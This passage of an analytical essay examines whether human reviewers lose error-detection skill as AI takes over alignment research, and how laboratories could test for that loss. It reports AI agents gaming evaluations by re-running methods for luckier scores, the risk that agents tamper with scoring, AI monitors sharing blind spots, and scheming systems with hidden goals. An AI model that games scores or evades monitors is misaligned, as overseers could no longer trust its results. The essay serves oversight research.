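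If the loss takes years, our reviewer misses 25% of serious errors in March 2028 instead of 20%. Staff turnover could then matter more than forgetting. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so at least four in five of its employees joined in that time. Many of the researchers who joined will have learned to do the work without AI elsewhere, but people who enter the field from now on will have fewer chances to. A laboratory could therefore end up with too few people who have the skill, even if none of its veterans lose it.

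If the problem is reduced attention, the timetable hardly matters, because attention can drop and recover quickly. Before a major decision, a laboratory could have its reviewers work without AI for a few days and show them which planted errors they missed. But somebody has to notice the drop first, and the reviewers may feel as careful as ever. Their attention could also drop again as soon as they go back to relying on the AI.

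### Why misses rise faster than detection falls

Suppose a body of research contains 100 serious errors. Our reviewer used to catch 80 of them and now catches 63. Her detection rate has fallen by about a fifth, but the number of errors she misses has nearly doubled, from 20 to 37. The proportional increase in misses is larger for better reviewers. After the same relative decline, a reviewer who used to catch 95 errors would catch 75, and her misses would rise from 5 to 25.

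A second reviewer helps a lot if the two miss errors independently. An error gets through only if both miss it, so when each missed 20% of errors, together they missed 4% (0.20 × 0.20). If each one's miss rate rises to 37%, together they miss about 14% (0.37 × 0.37). That is still less than the 20% that one reviewer missed before the decline, but more than three times what the pair missed.

If only one of the two reviewers had declined, together they would miss about 7% of errors. A laboratory can't count on that when AI assistance causes the decline, because both reviewers probably started using it at about the same time.

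AI assistance may also weaken both reviewers on the same kinds of error, so that their misses are no longer independent. Suppose half the serious errors are in code, which neither reviewer writes any more, and half are in experimental design. If each reviewer now catches 46% of the code errors and still catches 80% of the design errors, each catches 63% overall. Together they miss 29% of the code errors and 4% of the design errors, or about 17% overall, compared with 14% if their misses were fully independent. If they always missed the same errors, the second reviewer would add nothing and 37% would get through.

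The second reviewer should therefore be someone with different habits, such as a researcher who still writes code by hand. The same applies to an AI reviewer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, that AI agents with the same underlying model and training data will tend to make related mistakes. They also list biases that human reviewers share.

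### The case for checking early and keeping reviewers in practice

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes an order in which AI could take over alignment research. Experiments can test some of it, such as a method for making a model lie less. Other work is conceptual, such as working out how an AI system might become dangerous or whether the evidence for its safety is good enough, and people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating the experimental kind, and would then use large amounts of automated experimental research to find better ways of checking the conceptual kind.

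He doesn't think AI systems that do research as well as top human experts would make people unnecessary, since the systems' safety might still depend on human evaluation. He also warns that the idea of leaving the problem to AI could make people complacent, and writes that human labour matters a great deal, "especially in the lead-up to automation".

Carlsmith's order puts the hardest judgements last, when human reviewers will have gone longest without doing the work themselves. If checking skill fades, that is a reason to make as many of these judgements as possible early. A laboratory could decide now, while it still has people who regularly run experiments by hand, what evidence would show that a future system is safe and which dangers that evidence has to cover.

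Many of the checks can't be done earlier, though, because the work to be checked doesn't exist yet. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI helps to assess the next, and each assessment has to estimate the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Nobody can check evidence in 2026 about a system that a laboratory will build in 2028. The laboratory would need some reviewers to keep practising error detection so that they can do those later checks.

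In METR's informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that is right, a laboratory that had a tenth of its researchers work without AI would lose only about 9% of its research output. If AI helps less than staff believe, the loss would be smaller. Finding volunteers may be harder than accepting this loss, since many programmers in METR's earlier experiment did not want to work without AI.

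A more serious objection is that practice may preserve a skill that isn't good enough. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research includes many tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training an AI to win human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. The AI may also make mistakes that no human would. One of their examples is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Choosing and training human judges carefully would help, but Bowkis and colleagues think it probably won't be enough.

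### The case for replacing unaided checks

The rival view is that laboratories should rely on experiments and AI reviewers, so that less depends on people spotting errors unaided. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this approach on ten known faults in language models, including deception and flattery. They gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to find training methods that reduce each one. The agents proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, received a score on several public tests and tried again.

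Before training began, another AI read the code and rejected any method that broke the rules, for example by using test data. The researchers kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the method that scored best on the visible tests beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the humans could not, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts per fault.

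Bad methods scored badly, so nobody had to read each failed method to find its flaw. A reviewer's fading skill would do little harm in work like this. AI can also take over some checks of published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI model must reproduce a paper's results, given the code and data behind them. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result shows that the code does what the paper reports, but not that the experiment measured the right thing.

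AI reviewers also have blind spots. After each run, Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor look for cheating, and it caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent re-ran an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. If the monitor caught only half the cases, the true number was 78. The agents and the AI that confirmed the cheating both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share weaknesses. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring.

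They chose these ten faults partly because good tests for them already existed, and they say the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They cite Bowkis and colleagues on this danger, so the two papers agree more than their titles suggest. The remaining dispute is over how much of alignment research people can turn into tests written in advance.

The overall judgement of whether a system is safe looks especially hard to turn into such a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model isn't scheming, but that share an assumption nobody has noticed. If the assumption had a 10% chance of being false, and all ten conclusions depended on it, there would be a 10% chance that all ten were wrong, even if every paper passed every test and replication. Someone has to notice the assumption, and for now that will probably be a human.

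### Whether a slower handover helps

A slower handover gives reviewers more time for each check, but they also spend longer working with AI before the handover is complete. Whether this harms them depends on how long people keep checking afterwards.

This example uses the slow case from the table and assumes that skill fades at a rate proportional to the share of the work that AI leads. That share rises steadily from 26% to 100%, over either 16 months or four years. The reviewer catches about 77% of serious errors at the end of the 16-month handover and about 71% at the end of the four-year one, so slowing down seems to have made things worse.

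But the two figures are for different dates. Four years after the start, the reviewer in the fast handover has spent another 32 months with AI leading everything, and she catches about 68%. If people still need to check the work at that point, the slower handover leaves them slightly better at it. Reviewers catch fewer errors under the slower handover only if human checking ends when the handover does.

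The length of exposure matters less in the other two cases. A reviewer whose ability drops within three months and then levels off loses no more of it in a slow handover, and she has more time to retrain. If the problem is inattention, the amount of work probably matters more than the number of months. Bowkis and colleagues expect that reviewers will have to work quickly and will miss more because of the volume of AI research, and a slower handover would ease that pressure.

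This argument assumes that the rest of AI development slows down too. Carlsmith's main reason for automating alignment research is that AI could greatly speed up capabilities research, and human researchers would be too slow and too few to keep up. A laboratory that slowed only the handover of alignment research to AI might preserve its reviewers' skill but fall behind on alignment itself. Having a few people work without AI while the rest of the handover goes ahead avoids most of that delay.

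### How a laboratory could test its own reviewers

A laboratory doesn't have to guess which case applies to its staff. It can plant known errors in research papers and code, have reviewers look for them with the AI off, and repeat the test some months later with new errors of similar difficulty. The number of errors it needs depends on the size of the fall it wants to detect. With p₁ and p₂ as the detection rates in the two periods and p̄ as their average, the usual formula for errors per period is

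n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real fall of the assumed size four times out of five. For a fall from 80% to 63%, n is about 110. Eleven reviewers could each read ten papers, with one planted error per paper. At two hours a paper, each reviewer would spend 20 hours in each period.

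Planting several errors in each paper would save time, but a reviewer who skims a paper will probably miss more than one of them. With five errors per paper and a correlation of 0.2 between misses in the same paper, the number of errors needed rises from 110 by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8, to about 200. That takes only 40 papers instead of 110, although five serious errors in a paper might make reviewers more alert. The test should also include papers without planted errors, so that the laboratory can count false alarms as well as misses.

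Researchers have already proposed similar tests. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether AI help improves their judgement. Both tests would measure how well people detect errors with AI help. To find a loss of skill, a laboratory would need to add a round without AI and repeat it over time.

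The laboratory could also separate ability from attention by running the test in two forms. In one, reviewers know that the papers contain planted errors and try hard to find them. In the other, the laboratory hides the errors in the reviewers' ordinary work and removes them afterwards so that no one relies on them. If reviewers do well when they know about the test and badly when they don't, they still have the skill but aren't using it.

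Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, especially if real AI mistakes are mostly the kind people overlook. Reviewers' scores on planted errors would then overstate how much they catch in practice, but falling scores could still reveal a decline in skill. The cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues recorded would be more realistic test cases, but 39 are too few for a whole test.

Most laboratories have also missed the chance to measure how well their reviewers detected errors before they began using AI routinely. If reviewers lose a fifth of their detection rate within three months and then level off, tests in 2027 and 2028 would both give 63%, and the laboratory would wrongly conclude that there had been no decline. It could instead pick half its reviewers at random to work without AI for a few months, with feedback on the errors they miss, and then compare the two halves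 on about 110 errors each. If the half that practised without AI did better, the laboratory would know either that skill or attention had been lost and could be restored, or that reviewers can still improve with training.

A slow loss is much harder to detect. In the slow case, the fall by March 2028 is from 80% to 75%, and confirming it would take about 1,100 planted errors per period. A test with 110 planted errors would miss it about six times out of seven.
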